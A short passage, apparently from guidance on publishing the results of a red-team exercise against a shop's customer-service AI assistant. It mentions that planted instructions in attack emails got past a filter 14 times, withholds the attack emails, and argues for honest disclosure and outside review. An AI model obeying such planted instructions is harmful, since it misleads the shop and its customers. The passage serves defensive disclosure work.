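| Remaining risk | Planted instructions can still mislead the model. The head of customer service has accepted the risk for three months |
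| Not tested | Discrimination, cruel replies, and attacks by a criminal group with months to work |
| Withheld | The attack emails, which might work on other companies' assistants. The model's developer has copies |

Leaving out the 14 successes would make readers think the filter works much better than it does. A fraudster couldn't learn how to write the email from that number. The shop should keep its exact daily refund limit private, since a fraudster who knew it could stay just below it.

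A summary is of little use if it gives only the number of experts, attacks or weaknesses, such as the figure of 139 from NIST's exercise in Arlington.

The contractors should check the summary before it is published, because the shop has an interest in making the results look good. The rules of engagement can give the contractors the right to correct the summary publicly if the shop leaves out a serious finding.
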